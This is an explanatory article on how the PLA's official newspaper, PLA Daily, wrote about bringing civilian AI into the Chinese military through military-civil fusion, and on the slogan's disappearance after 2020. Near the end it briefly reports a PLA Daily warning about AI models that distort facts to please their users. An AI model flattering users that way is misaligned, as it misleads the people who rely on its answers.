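# PLA Daily on military-civil fusion in artificial intelligence

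## What are PLA Daily and military-civil fusion, and how did AI bring them together?

PLA Daily (解放军报), first published on 1 January 1956, is the official newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. Military-civil fusion (军民融合) is a Chinese state strategy for sharing technology, people and resources between the civilian economy and defence. In the late 2010s the newspaper ran articles on how fusion could bring artificial intelligence from the companies and universities developing it into the armed forces. How much those articles prove depends on who runs the paper, who reads it and what kind of article each one is.

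### Who runs the paper and who reads it

PLA Daily belongs to the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the PLA and that Xi Jinping chairs. According to State Media Monitor's *People’s Liberation Army Daily* (2026), a profile from a project that classifies news outlets by who controls them, the paper is part of the PLA News Communication Centre, which answers to the Commission's Political Work Department. The military formed the Centre in February 2018 by merging the paper with its other main news outlets. The department handles Party, ideological and personnel work in the forces. The paper's journalists are serving soldiers or civilian employees of the military, which decides their promotions. No outside board or regulator can overrule the department on what the paper prints.

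Xi Jinping sent PLA Daily's staff a letter for the paper's 70th anniversary, and Zhang Shengmin, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, read it out at a meeting in Beijing. According to Xinhua's *Xi congratulates PLA Daily on its 70th anniversary* (2025), Zhang added that the paper should remain steadfast in conveying the voice of the Party's Central Committee and the Commission.

PLA Daily's readers are mostly soldiers. Anyone can buy a copy for 0.80 yuan, but military rules call for a subscription in every squad, so much of the circulation is institutional, as State Media Monitor notes. In *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (2019), Dennis Blasko, a former US Army attaché in China, described official military media as the PLA talking to itself. In testimony to a US congressional commission the same month, he said that units probably studied the PLA's Chinese-language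 self-criticism in compulsory political training, and that bad news rarely reached English-language publications from China. An English digest of PLA Daily may therefore give a rosier picture than the Chinese original.

*The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, a 2025 research paper from the German institute SWP, treats Chinese media reports above all as communication with the Party leadership or on its behalf. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *China Brief*, a journal of the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, are more optimistic, within limits, about whether outsiders can trust PLA Daily. Their editor, Arran Hope, would never take the newspaper's word as fact, but thinks it a better guide to the Party's thinking than most other sources, because a leadership that wants millions of its own members to act on a message has little reason to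 obscure it. That seems right for the Party's intentions, but it doesn't show that the army followed the newspaper's instructions.

### Kinds of article and their authority

A report of a speech by a top leader carries the most weight. The text usually comes from Xinhua, the state news agency, after officials have vetted it, and its authority comes from the leader, whichever newspaper prints it. For example, the local paper in Shaoyang, a city in Hunan, ran Xinhua's report of Xi's 2017 speech on fusion, so its readers got the leader's line just as readers of PLA Daily did. But these reports are digests, in which Xinhua's reporters paraphrase the speech and choose what to leave out.

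Editorials (社论) and commentator articles (评论员文章) come next, and in both the editors speak for PLA Daily as an institution. Editorials are rarer and rank higher. On national policy both stand at least a step below the equivalent pieces in People's Daily, which speaks for the Central Committee, but on military matters analysts read them word by word. K. Tristan Tang, also in *China Brief*, compared the editorials that PLA Daily ran after the fall of two vice chairmen of the Commission. In October 2025 the editors wrote that He Weidong had seriously undermined the system that gives the chairman final say, and in January 2026 they wrote that Zhang Youxia had seriously "trampled" on it. Tang inferred from this and six other differences that Zhang had openly defied Xi. The change of verb is weak evidence for so strong a conclusion, and Hope, who read the same months of coverage, warns that after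 a purge it is easy to find confirmation in every article.

Signed theory articles are essays published under the author's own name, often by an officer or a researcher at a military academy. They do not necessarily state official policy, but because the editors chose to print them, their opinions presumably fall within what the political department will tolerate. A single essay shows only that its author held a view and the editors accepted it for print, while a run of similar essays can show which way a debate is leaning.

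News features describe a unit, an exercise, a laboratory or a company. They carry the least authority as statements of policy, but they contain details that theory essays tend to lack, such as names, places and pieces of equipment. Those details can be more useful than an editorial for learning what the army did with civilian technology. Reporters at a paper with this mandate look for success, so one good case is weak evidence of how common such cases were.

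PLA Daily published more than 2,600 editorials, commentaries and theoretical articles in 2025, or about seven a day, according to its own count as reported by State Media Monitor. A researcher can therefore find a quotation to support almost any thesis about Chinese military thinking. The kind of article a quotation comes from, and whether the paper published others like it, matter more than how striking the quotation is.

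### What military-civil fusion is

Fusion works in two directions. Civilian technology, companies and specialists move into defence. The Chinese shorthand for the companies' part is 民参军, which means opening military research and supply to firms outside the state defence industry. Military technology also moves into civilian use (军转民). For example, the military developed China's BeiDou satellite navigation system, which ordinary smartphones now use.

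Transfer from the military to the civilian economy came first. In the 1980s the government converted arms factories to make civilian goods, but little commercial innovation flowed back into weapons. Large state-owned companies kept most of the defence market and had a strong incentive to keep newcomers out. Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, was already calling for "fusion-style" development in 2007. Under Xi, the policy rose in rank and the institutions behind it changed.

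According to *中共現階段「軍民融合」發展戰略之研究* (陳, 2018), an article in a Taiwanese military journal, the leadership asked for "deep" fusion in March 2013 and adopted the deep development of fusion as a formal concept that November, and Xi made fusion part of national strategy on 12 March 2015. In Xinhua's English account of that day's speech (Xinhua, 2015), Xi called fusion a unique advantage of the Chinese armed forces, wanted the law to govern how officials carried it out, and urged the PLA to support local economies in return. Xinhua translated the term as "civil-military integration". Later official translations use "military-civilian integration", and most foreign analysts now write "military-civil fusion". Anyone searching English-language archives needs to know that all three translate the same Chinese term.

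On 22 January 2017 the Party leadership set up a Central Commission for Military-Civil Fusion Development, with Xi as its head and Premier Li Keqiang among the deputies. It was meant to settle disputes between ministries, provinces and the military that none of them could settle alone. It held its first full meeting that June.

### The speech of 12 March 2017

Between those two dates Xi explained the strategy to the PLA's delegates at the annual session of the national legislature. The fullest account is the Xinhua report by 李, 王 and 王 (2017), *加快建立军民融合创新体系 为我军建设提供强大科技支撑*, whose headline calls for building a fusion innovation system faster and giving the army strong scientific support. Xi said that a country's strategic competitiveness, its economic productivity and its army's fighting power were becoming ever more tightly coupled, and that military and civilian technologies were merging.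 Because China's civilian science had by then reached the world's front rank in some important fields, Xi argued, the conditions existed to do fusion better and faster.

Xi then gave instructions for both directions. He told the forces to seek out, cultivate and use frontier technologies that could serve defence, and to let military needs drive the work so that civilian resources served the army as far as possible. He wanted defence laboratories to get the greatest possible benefit from converting their own results to civilian use. He named defence technology and weapons as the main field of fusion and a measure of its progress.

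People mattered as much as equipment, and Xi wanted the PLA to keep training officers through civilian universities. But military needs were to guide this training, which would focus on scarce specialities, key universities and their strongest disciplines. In the system Xi described, joint-operations academies were the core, specialist service academies were the base, and civilian training supplemented both.

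Xi used his sharpest language about obstacles. He told officials to tear down walls, break the ice and remove thresholds, and blamed both institutional fences and vested interests. This is good evidence that in early 2017, two years after fusion had become national strategy, outsiders still found it hard to get into defence work.

English-language readers got much less of this. Xinhua's *Xi underlines innovation in military upgrading* (2017) is two sentences long. Zhao's China Daily report, *President urges PLA to use nation's expertise* (2017), emphasised the PLA's use of national scientific achievements to modernise its weapons.

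That August, the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission issued a special plan for fusion in science and technology through 2020. It turned the general line into administrative tasks: joint research, shared laboratories and facilities, and two-way transfer of results. *习近平军民融合发展战略思想形成与发展初探* (栾, 薛 and 唐, 2018) recounts how the Party congress in October listed fusion among seven national strategies and wrote it into the Party constitution. The paper already links fusion to a larger goal, "integrated national strategic systems and capabilities" (一体化国家战略体系和能力), a phrase that became more important after 2020.

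### Why AI suited the strategy

Xinhua's long report of the March speech does not mention artificial intelligence, but AI fitted Xi's description of a frontier technology better than almost anything else. The expertise in missiles and submarines lay with the state arms companies, and a civilian firm had little to offer beyond parts. The leading Chinese work in AI was in private companies and universities. *從軍民融合探討中共人工智慧運用於國防戰力之研究* (王, 2020), another article from a Taiwanese military journal, named Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, and ranked Baidu first in the world in speech recognition and self-driving technology. That ranking is generous, and an officer in Taiwan has reason not to underrate the other side, but this hardly affects the point about where the skills were.

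Much of this work was also dual-use, with both civilian and military applications. Software that transcribes phone calls can also transcribe intercepted radio messages, and the methods that let a car recognise a pedestrian can help a drone recognise a vehicle. The PLA could hope to draw on research that consumers and investors had already paid for. However, it is mainly the methods that carry over. A model trained on street scenes still needs military images, secure hardware and testing before a commander can rely on it. The PLA's ability to get companies to do that extra work depended on procurement rather than on AI.

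The State Council, China's cabinet, formally joined AI and military-civil fusion in its *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which is dated 8 July 2017 and was made public on 20 July. The plan presents AI as a new focus of international competition and a technology that the main developed countries were treating as a matter of national security. It is mostly about the economy, public services and research, and it aims to build a first-mover advantage for China and make the country a leading world centre of AI innovation by 2030. DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, provides an English version in *Full Translation* (2017).

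Fusion in AI is one of the plan's six main tasks, and it gets a single paragraph. In it the State Council calls for basic theory and common technologies that military and civilian users can share, and for regular channels between research institutes, universities, companies and the defence industry. It names three military uses for AI:

- support for command decisions
- military simulation and wargaming (军事推演)
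- defence equipment

The same paragraph encourages strong civilian research teams to join major defence AI projects, calls for common technical standards, and provides for defence AI to move into civilian use. It therefore covers both directions of fusion. The list of uses is short and general, and it mentions no weapon, budget or quota for private suppliers.

The covering notice is addressed to provincial governments, ministries and agencies directly under the State Council. The PLA is not included because it answers to the Central Military Commission. The State Council could tell the civilian side to make its AI available to the PLA, but it could not make the PLA buy any.

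### Intelligentized warfare

The military's own reason for wanting AI came from a theory about how war changes. PLA writers say that machines transformed warfare first, then information technology did, and AI will do so next. They call the coming stage intelligentized warfare (智能化战争), in which AI is as central as networks, sensors and precision weapons were in the stage before. They have in mind software that helps commanders decide, unmanned systems that act in groups, and a pace of combat that people may struggle to follow. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), an early English-language study of the subject, is named for the point at which human thinking can no longer keep up with the fighting.

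The theory had reached China's top leadership by October 2017, when Xi's report to the Party congress called for faster development of military "intelligentization". The government's 2019 defence white paper was more cautious about timing and described intelligentized warfare as on the horizon. 王 saw fusion as the PLA's intended route to that kind of warfare, with AI going into command decisions, exercises and weapons as the forces moved to a flatter, more networked command system. If AI was going to matter that much in war, and the people who understood it best worked for internet companies and universities, the PLA had a reason to care about fusion well beyond cheaper supplies. Contributors to PLA Daily took up that argument in the following years.

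## What did PLA Daily argue about civilian AI in the late 2010s?

Most of the PLA Daily articles on AI that foreign scholars have picked out from these years are theory essays in which officers explained how AI would change war. The paper's news pages also covered AI as a Chinese business success. The argument that the army should get its AI from companies and universities is harder to find in either the essays or the news coverage. The general in charge of the military's science commission came closest to making it, on the newspaper's website. The rest of the argument comes from Xi Jinping's speeches, government plans and other publications.

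### The essays on future war

Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* cites a good sample of the 2016 and 2017 essays in its notes, and He Lei's essay followed in August 2018. All the essays below are signed theory articles.

| Date | Author and post | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January 2016 | Pang Hongliang, professor at the National Defense University | The dawn of a military revolution based on AI |
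| 20 January 2017 | Yang Xueshan, former vice-minister of industry and information technology | AI as the core of the information revolution |
| 23 January 2017 | Zhu Qichao of the National University of Defense Technology, Wang Jingling, and Li Daguang of the National Defense University | AI as the way into intelligentized warfare |
| 8 June 2017 | Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao | Whether AI can replace commanders |
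| 14 July 2017 | Li Renbo and Tian Qiong | AI for small, scattered units |
| 29 September 2017 | Li Renbo and Huang Jin | A cool look at the enthusiasm for AI |
| 8 August 2018 | He Lei, a vice president of the Academy of Military Science in 2017 | Why intelligentized warfare is not far off |

Kania credits the essays by Yang and by Li Renbo to China Military Online, PLA Daily's website, but the links lead to the site's archive of the printed newspaper.

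Pang had been writing about this kind of warfare since the early 2000s. Kania cites the 2016 essay to show how closely Chinese officers were following the "Third Offset", an American strategy for staying ahead of rival powers through AI, robotics and related technologies. Zhu, Wang and Li called data the strategic resource of the information age and said it would be even more valuable once AI could mine it. Xinhua carried a version of their article the same day under Li's name alone. Kania uses that version as one source on how Chinese officers expected AI to be used: in unmanned weapons, in support for command decisions, and in machines that extend human stamina, skill and intellect.

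Chen and Zhou took their question from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol, and PLA strategists held seminars on what the match meant for command. Chen and Zhou compared the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander planning a campaign. Although a commercial laboratory built AlphaGo, the lessons that Kania reports are all about command, not about where armies should get such software.

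Li Renbo's two essays were more practical. In one, Li and Tian imagined AI helping isolated units with their missions, and even with political education and psychological counselling. In the other, Li and Huang warned that AI is not all-powerful and that the forces should choose applications according to real military requirements. That advice is close to Xi's instruction to the PLA's delegates six months earlier.

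None of this is an argument for military-civil fusion. Kania writes that officers and academics were stressing deeper fusion for technologies such as AI, but cites as evidence an article by An Weiping in the newspaper Global Times, a Xinhua report, and an essay in the Party journal Qiushi. The observation that AI innovation had moved to the private sector is Kania's own.

Scholars also cite PLA Daily essays from 2018 for their ideas about war. Iida Masafumi (2020), in *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト*, a Japanese study of how the PLA sees AI's effect on war, cites an essay that Li Shijiang and co-authors published in the paper on 26 July 2018. The debate Iida summarises is about people and machines sharing command decisions, unmanned systems doing most of the fighting, and combat spreading into the minds of political leaders and commanders. Scholars cite He Lei's essay, published two weeks after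 Li Shijiang's, for its account of history, in which intelligentized warfare is a fifth age after cold weapons, firearms, mechanisation and information technology. It is quite possible that some of these essays also discussed fusion, since a scholar interested in theories of war has little reason to mention a paragraph on suppliers.

### How the paper reported commercial AI

PLA Daily's current-affairs page for 11 January 2018 is a good example of how the newspaper wrote about civilian AI when war was not the subject. The page carried three signed pieces on the digital economy. In one, Liu Qishan and Jiang Fengyuan admired Alibaba Cloud's "City Brain", Baidu's DuerOS voice system, and a state electronics group's platform for detecting social risks. They quoted Baidu's founder, Li Yanhong, on uses for AI in finance, property, education, medicine, energy and logistics.

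The longest piece, by Xie Chun, Yang Shengzhao and Fang Shuai, presents AI as a new engine for the Chinese economy. Fang was a reporter for China National Defense News, a sister paper. The piece was prompted by the government's 2018 to 2020 action plan for the AI industry, which followed the national AI plan of July 2017.

Xie, Yang and Fang began with China's progress. Chinese researchers had written nearly a fifth of the world's AI papers between 2007 and 2016, the country ranked second in AI patents granted, and more Chinese AI companies had started up in the past two years than in the ten before. They wrote that commercial demand, especially from the internet, had created AI. That was a fair description of the Chinese industry in 2018, but it is wrong as a history of AI, because universities founded the field and the American military paid for much of the early research.

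The article then turned to what AI was doing for ordinary industries. It quoted Li Deyi, president of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence and a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who expected AI to affect every industry and perhaps every person's life. For the next three years, Li named manufacturing, agriculture, logistics, finance, commerce and the home. The article did not mention that Li was also a major general. According to Kania, he had been deputy director of a military research institute that was central to developing the PLA's integrated command platform.

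The last part of the article is about weaknesses. Yang Fangchun, the association's executive vice president, listed gaps between China and the developed countries in basic theory, chips, software and hardware, and thought laws and technical standards also needed work. Xie, Yang and Fang added that an established company would find it expensive and risky to develop AI alone. They passed on advice from people in the industry that such companies should rely on the big technology platforms, which would open up common technologies and resources to others. The established companies should look for places to apply AI, and the government should use market methods to stop the platforms from becoming monopolies.

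Nobody on the page mentioned a military use of AI. Xie, Yang and Fang did not suggest that the army turn to Baidu and Alibaba, although their reasoning would apply to it. Much like those established companies, an army has plenty of uses for AI and few people who can build it. The word for fusion (融合) appears several times, always for joining AI or digital technology to the civilian economy. Liu and Jiang cited the 2017 plan's target of a core AI industry worth more than one trillion yuan by 2030, but left out the plan's paragraph on defence.

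On this economics page, PLA Daily covered the country's leading AI companies at length for a military readership without presenting them as suppliers to the army. One page isn't enough to establish what the paper argued elsewhere.

### The case for bringing civilian AI into defence

The full argument for fusion in AI starts from the claim that the most advanced work was happening outside the army. Xie, Yang and Fang supplied most of the evidence for this claim, although they used it for another purpose. The next premise is that the technology is dual-use, as Li Deyi's research on self-driving cars shows. Kania mentions a report that members of a Central Military Commission expert group on unmanned systems visited a new test area intended for both military and civilian vehicles, though she had seen only one source that referred to the group.

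The PLA's slow adoption of information technology also gave the argument urgency. Participants in a 2016 workshop on AlphaGo, written up in the journal China Military Science, worried about another "generational gap" with the American military. If a closed research system had contributed to the earlier delay, keeping AI research closed would risk repeating it. In *总体国家安全能力的生产方式变革*, an article on changing how China produces its security capabilities, the Peking University scholar Qi Haotian (2019) described defence research, production and supply as an independent, monopolistic closed loop that fusion should open to the rest of the country.

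PLA Daily concluded that the army should tell outsiders what it needs and let them take part. *探討中國大陸軍民融合發展下之軍隊建設* (Ge Huimin, 2021), a Taiwanese study of how fusion had helped build up the PLA, describes stating requirements and sharing military resources with civilians as two of the army's main tasks.

Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission, covered more of this argument than any of the essayists. He expected AI to change how the forces organise units, fight, equip themselves and generate combat power. He urged the PLA to use the moment to overtake its rivals, and warned that "whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" His phrase for overtaking, 弯道超车, literally means passing another car on a bend. The economist Zhang Deyong used the same phrase about the digital economy on PLA Daily's page of January 2018. Kania also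 cites Liu's remarks for the slogan "shared construction, shared enjoyment, and shared use", which describes how military and civilian researchers were to work together.

Liu's remarks appeared on China Military Online, under a headline that identified him as a deputy to the national legislature. Kania gives the date as 17 March 2017, but the date in the link is 7 March. The earlier date is more likely, since the legislature's annual session closed on 15 March. If so, Liu spoke a few days before Xi's speech on fusion and was not simply repeating it. Liu's rank gives his remarks more weight than a professor's essay, but a report on the newspaper's website is not evidence that the printed paper made the same argument.

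The case for civilian AI is weakest on the data needed to adapt it for military use. The PLA would need data about its own forces and those of possible enemies, and Kania thinks it might struggle to collect and share that data even internally. Zhu, Wang and Li were right that data is valuable, but Chinese internet companies grew strong on data about shoppers and drivers. Military laboratories have better access to the data that matters in war, which is probably the best argument for keeping some of the work inside the military.

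### Companies, universities and people

PLA Daily named commercial firms and their products, and its January 2018 page described what Baidu and Alibaba Cloud could do. The newspaper did not say what the army might order from them, or how. A government notice from the same year was more specific about needs. In 工业和信息化部 (2018), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the defence industry regulator asked for entries to a catalogue of civilian technologies that the military and the arms industry might use. The fields included target recognition, image processing, big data, cloud computing, simulation and intelligent unmanned equipment.

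Research institutes and universities could also apply under the notice, and the Ministry of Education and the Chinese Academy of Sciences could put forward entries of their own. On the January page, Xie, Yang and Fang mentioned combining industry, teaching and research and reported that the government would set up key laboratories, but they named no university or project. Kania's account of joint military-civilian laboratories draws on other publications, such as People's Daily, Science and Technology Daily and the education press.

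Of the channels for fusion, the articles cover people least. Qi describes joint training by the military and civilian institutions as the main form of fusion on the "software" side, meaning ideas, command ability and specialists rather than equipment. But the PLA Daily essays that Kania cites are about machines and commanders, and she does not draw on them for recruitment. Li Deyi, who held a general's rank and led a civilian AI association during his career, would have been an obvious person to ask about this.

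The omission matters because specialists were scarce. Kania cites LinkedIn figures from early 2017 of 50,000 people working in AI in China and 850,000 in the United States. LinkedIn probably undercounts China, where fewer people use it, but Kania also reports that Chinese technology companies were competing hard for talent from Silicon Valley. The boom in AI start-ups that PLA Daily welcomed in January 2018 would have made it harder for the army to hire specialists.

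### The obstacles and the proposed remedies

Liu Guozhi named two problems, duplicated work and the lack of common standards. When military and civilian laboratories can't see each other's work, both may pay to solve the same problem. Without shared standards, a civilian component may not fit a military system even when it works well. Liu proposed building and using resources jointly. Kania, citing an article in China Youth Daily, adds two obstacles: the PLA tended to buy from the state defence industry, and private companies had trouble meeting its standards.

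The civilian newspaper 科技日报 (2018), or Science and Technology Daily, interviewed managers of firms trying to enter defence work in November 2018. Yang Junfei's company, which makes measurement and control technology, had applied for secrecy clearance in 2016. The rules then required a military contract before clearance, but military buyers wanted the clearance before they would sign a contract. The company got a contract indirectly by supplying technology to firms that already had clearance, and then applied again.

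Several military units asked Beijing Zhongchuang Zhixiang, a drone start-up founded in 2018, about its helicopter drone before the design was final. But a company had to be three years old to apply for the secrecy certificate. Another firm made virtual training systems but could sell them to the military only through partners, which raised its costs. Tan Yungang, a former air force procurement engineer, told 科技日报 that reviews and permits were making entry very slow for private companies.

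None of the three companies was selling AI itself, but drones and simulation were both on the ministry's list, and an AI start-up needing the same clearance would have faced the same rules. In a fast-moving field, a young company's product could become obsolete during a three-year wait. A company can avoid the wait by working through a cleared partner, but it then has to share the revenue and leave the partner in charge of the customer relationship.

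The catalogue dealt with a different problem, that military buyers might not know what civilian firms could offer. 工业和信息化部 asked local governments to screen the entries and send no more than about 40 in each field, with a secrecy review to keep out classified information. A listing could bring a company to a buyer's attention, but the notice gave the company no clearance or licence. The notice described what the army wanted only as a list of broad fields, and it offered no access to the military data that an AI developer would need.

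## How prominent was the theme, and what has happened to it since 2020?

Nobody appears to have published a year-by-year count of the phrase 军民融合 (military-civil fusion) in PLA Daily, alone or together with 人工智能 (artificial intelligence). Researchers could make one using East View's *Jiefangjun Bao (PLA Daily) Digital Archive*, a commercial database that holds the paper's full text from 1956 to 2024. Without a count, the case that fusion was a prominent theme in the late 2010s rests mostly on documents from outside the newspaper. There is much better evidence that officials dropped the phrase around 2020, though they kept most of the policy.

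### Signs of a peak

China's five-year plans are the government's main statements of policy. The plan for 2011 to 2015 used the phrase "military-civil fusion" four times and the plan for 2016 to 2020 used it ten times, according to *China's Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. *Research Hotspots and Trend of Military-Civilian Integration*, a survey of 513 papers from 2004 to 2018, dates the boom in Chinese research to after 2011, with the richest work between 2015 and 2018, and finds that researchers largely took their direction from policy.

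Another Chinese paper, *A Quantitative Study on Policy Text of In-depth Development of Civil-military Integration*, scores 111 national fusion policies from 2013 to 2019 on their strength, aims and measures. The combined score rose and then fell, and the average stayed low. Most of the policies offered guidance, and they left much of the specialist training to local governments.

As the army's own newspaper, PLA Daily probably followed the same pattern, but this is an inference, and it is weaker for AI than for fusion in general. The fusion section of the 2016 plan named the sea, space and cyberspace as areas for major projects, but not AI. The AI essays from those years that foreign scholars cite are mostly about how armies will fight. Fusion was certainly a leading national policy, but it is only a reasonable guess that PLA Daily gave a lot of space to fusion in AI.

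### When the phrase disappeared

*The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2026 article in The Diplomat, traces the phrase through a decade of official texts. The table combines its findings with the counts above and with press reports from 2020 and 2021.

| Date | Document | Use of 军民融合 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | 13th Five-Year Plan | Ten mentions and its own subsection |
| October 2017 | Party constitution | Listed among seven national strategies |
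| March 2019 | Government work report | Last appearance in these annual reports |
| July 2019 | Defence white paper | A passing reference |
| May 2020 | Government work report | Absent |
| October 2020 | Party recommendations for the 14th plan | Absent |
| March 2021 | 14th Five-Year Plan | Absent |
| October 2022 | Revised Party constitution | Still listed |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | Absent |

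The phrase "military-civil fusion" had been in every work report since 2014, so its omission in 2020 stood out, as Ho pointed out at the time in *Has China gone into stealth mode with its military-civil fusion plans?* Xi seems to have last used it in public in 2019. The provinces also moved away from the phrase. Shandong's plan for 2016 to 2020 had a whole section on fusion, but in its next plan the phrase appeared only in the name of a zone in Qingdao.

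The English version of the 2019 white paper translated "military-civil fusion" as "aligning civil and military endeavors". This may have been an early attempt to make it sound milder to foreigners, although official translators had never settled on one English term.

### Why officials stopped using it

American pressure is the most common explanation. Liza Tobin, who was director for China on the US National Security Council from 2019 to 2021, told The Wire China (*China's Military-Civil Defusion*, 2024) that Washington had deliberately talked about fusion more and "made it radioactive". Tobin worked for the administration that ran this campaign, which gives her some motive to think it succeeded. But the timing fits, since Vice President Mike Pence attacked fusion in October 2019 and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo did so in January 2020, after the last work report to use the phrase and before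 the first to leave it out.

Most of the penalties came after Chinese officials had dropped the phrase. President Trump barred some Chinese students and researchers with links to military-civil fusion in May 2020, and restricted American investment in 31 companies that November. If the officials dropped the phrase because of the United States, they were reacting to speeches and the prospect of sanctions. The sanctions then gave them a reason not to bring it back.

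Company filings are the best evidence of concealment. In 2018 the state set up a National Military-Civilian Fusion Industry Investment Fund, whose largest shareholders are the Ministry of Finance and two state defence groups. The Wire China found at least 18 listed companies that had deleted the characters for "military-civil fusion" from the fund's name in their shareholder reports or replaced them with asterisks. Companies would not put asterisks in a shareholder's legal name just because the phrase had fallen out of official favour. They were hiding the phrase because they thought it would cost them money.

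Cheung (2023) offers a different explanation in *National Strategic Integration and Building of China's Strategic Power*, arguing that the leadership shelved fusion by the end of the 2010s amid foreign criticism and replaced it with the bigger and bolder "national strategic integration". In this account, the new term appeared in 2017, stayed obscure until 2022 and became prominent after Xi used it in March 2023.

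However, Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Seeks to Reinvigorate Military-Civilian Integration* notes that Xi's report to the 2017 Party congress had already called for both. Officials could therefore still talk about fusion's goal after they stopped naming fusion. Defense One (2021) noticed that the recommendations for the 14th plan left out fusion, repeated Xi's long-term goal, and added a phrase about unity between the army and the people that goes back to Mao.

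China has a long history of this kind of relabelling. Each generation of Party leaders has had its own version of the idea, according to Air University's *Military-Civil Fusion Lexicon*, a US Air Force reference guide. The term "fusion" replaced 军民结合, usually translated as "civil-military integration".

Officials retired the slogan, as Cheung says, but "shelved" is too strong a word for the policy. The Party constitution still lists fusion as a strategy, and the provincial fusion commissions still exist; Shandong's was operating in 2025. Guangdong's 2021 plan contained almost nothing about fusion, but its appendix mentioned a forthcoming five-year plan for the "deep development" of fusion, which the province has never published.

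It is also possible that fusion had become routine and no longer needed a slogan. This is somewhat plausible, since a government that is already working on laws for fusion has less need to promote it. In October 2018 the central fusion commission adopted a document on putting fusion on a legal footing. According to Xinhua (2018), the commission wanted legislation to cover the key fields as soon as possible, and it also wanted far fewer approvals, lower barriers to entry and competitive procurement.

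But much of that work remained unfinished. Kania (2023) told a US congressional commission in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* that officials had cut the number of certificates a defence supplier needed from four to three, but that proposals for a fusion law seemed to have stalled. Three years later, Jamestown Foundation's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* took the repetition of old defence policies in the 15th Five-Year Plan as a sign that earlier reforms had achieved little. Routine might partly explain the theme's absence from the work reports, but it can't explain the asterisks. Foreign scrutiny explains more of the evidence than either of the other two reasons, and the existing vocabulary made the change easy.

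### What officials kept

The 14th Five-Year Plan of March 2021 is the clearest case of a change in wording without a change in policy. It never uses the term 军民融合, but it calls for deeper "military-civil" collaboration in science and technology, and for joint planning in a list of fields, quoted by Kania, that includes AI. AI was not among the fields that the 2016 plan singled out for fusion.

Ho found in *China ignores US fears with strategy to use civilian tech for military* that the 2020 work report no longer used the label "military-civil fusion", but the guide to the report still included joint military and civilian technology work. The 14th Five-Year Plan also included pledges to encourage private firms to work with the defence industry, according to Chan in *China planning to step up use of civilian know-how*.

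The PLA also offered funding. Its Equipment Development Department openly invites civilian universities, institutes and companies to submit technologies with military uses, through a programme called 慧眼行动 (roughly "discerning eye"). The programme offers up to 2 million yuan for a technology that needs more development, and up to 10 million yuan for one that could go into equipment within one to three years, according to *中共促進 AI 軍事應用之軍民融合策略初探* (Wang, 2025), a study from a Taiwanese defence institute. The notice Wang cites dates from February 2021, a month before the government published a five-year plan that did not use the word "fusion".

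This evidence shows that the phrase's absence is a poor guide to whether the leadership still wanted military-civil fusion in AI, but it does not show how much civilian AI reached the armed forces.

### PLA Daily's calls for civilian help

The clearest known appeal for civilian help in PLA Daily after 2020 came in March 2025, about two months after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a cheap and capable language model. The newspaper reported that military delegates at the annual session of the national legislature and its advisory body had asked for more civilian resources in emerging technologies. *China's PLA seeks civilian industry's help for military expansion*, in the Indian magazine The Week, gives an English account but omits the title and date of the original article.

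The Week quotes Liu Shuwei, an air force lieutenant general, who wanted a new "model of transforming local emerging field resources" into preparation for war. "Local" is probably a literal translation of 地方, which Chinese soldiers use for anything civilian. Liu asked for research centres on unmanned systems and on underwater and cyberspace warfare. Liu also wanted better certification, bidding and procurement for civilian suppliers.

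These requests resemble what small drone and simulation firms had complained about in 2018 and what Xi's commission had ordered that October. That a general still had to ask for them more than six years later suggests the reform had not gone very far. The magazine's writers made the link to DeepSeek. Liu's quoted remarks don't mention the company or language models.

At the same session in 2025, Xi asked the military delegates to draw on civilian strengths and resources and to speed up the development of "new-quality combat power" (新质战斗力), an official phrase for military strength that comes from emerging technologies. The instruction was much the same as in 2017, but at that meeting both Xi and the delegates had spoken of fusion by name, the delegates in connection with defence transport, as Li and colleagues reported.

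PLA Daily's 2026 commentaries on AI seem to be less about suppliers. On 23 April the newspaper argued that the American and Israeli campaign against Iran was the first to use AI through the whole cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence to assessing the results. Liu, in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*, reports that the commentary called for faster adoption, with an emphasis on early warning, tracking and predicting an enemy's intentions. These priorities are all military functions and do not include companies, universities or civilian specialists.

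PLA Daily's *浅析AI赋能机理* (2026), which People's Daily Online reprinted on 3 November, discusses how AI "empowers" operations. According to its summary, AI is changing how armies win at every stage of combat. The summary does not mention who builds the software, but a summary of a theory essay would probably leave out any paragraph on suppliers, so this is weak evidence either way.

Other recent articles deal with using AI safely. In *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, Liu describes one that warns about models that distort facts to please their users. PLA Daily contributors who discuss AI and command repeatedly say that a human commander must have the final authority, according to War on the Rocks. Both concerns apply to any army that expects to have AI, regardless of who supplies it.

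### Two studies of the paper's AI coverage

Two studies have measured how much PLA Daily publishes about AI, though neither set out to measure its coverage of military-civil fusion. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) examined all of the approximately 370 articles on military theory that the newspaper published in 2023 and found that 132, more than a third, referred to intelligentization or the military use of AI. Takagi, a Japanese army colonel writing in the American journal Joint Force Quarterly, chose 2023 because Xi had mentioned intelligentization three times at the Party congress in October 2022. However, Takagi is wrong that the concept was missing from the 2017 congress.

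Takagi sorted the articles by what AI would do in war:

- military decision-making: 40 articles
- unmanned weapons: 27
- cognitive operations, which aim to influence what people think and feel: 14
- awareness of the battlefield: 10

Others covered training, logistics and weapons development. Takagi had no category for companies, universities or fusion.

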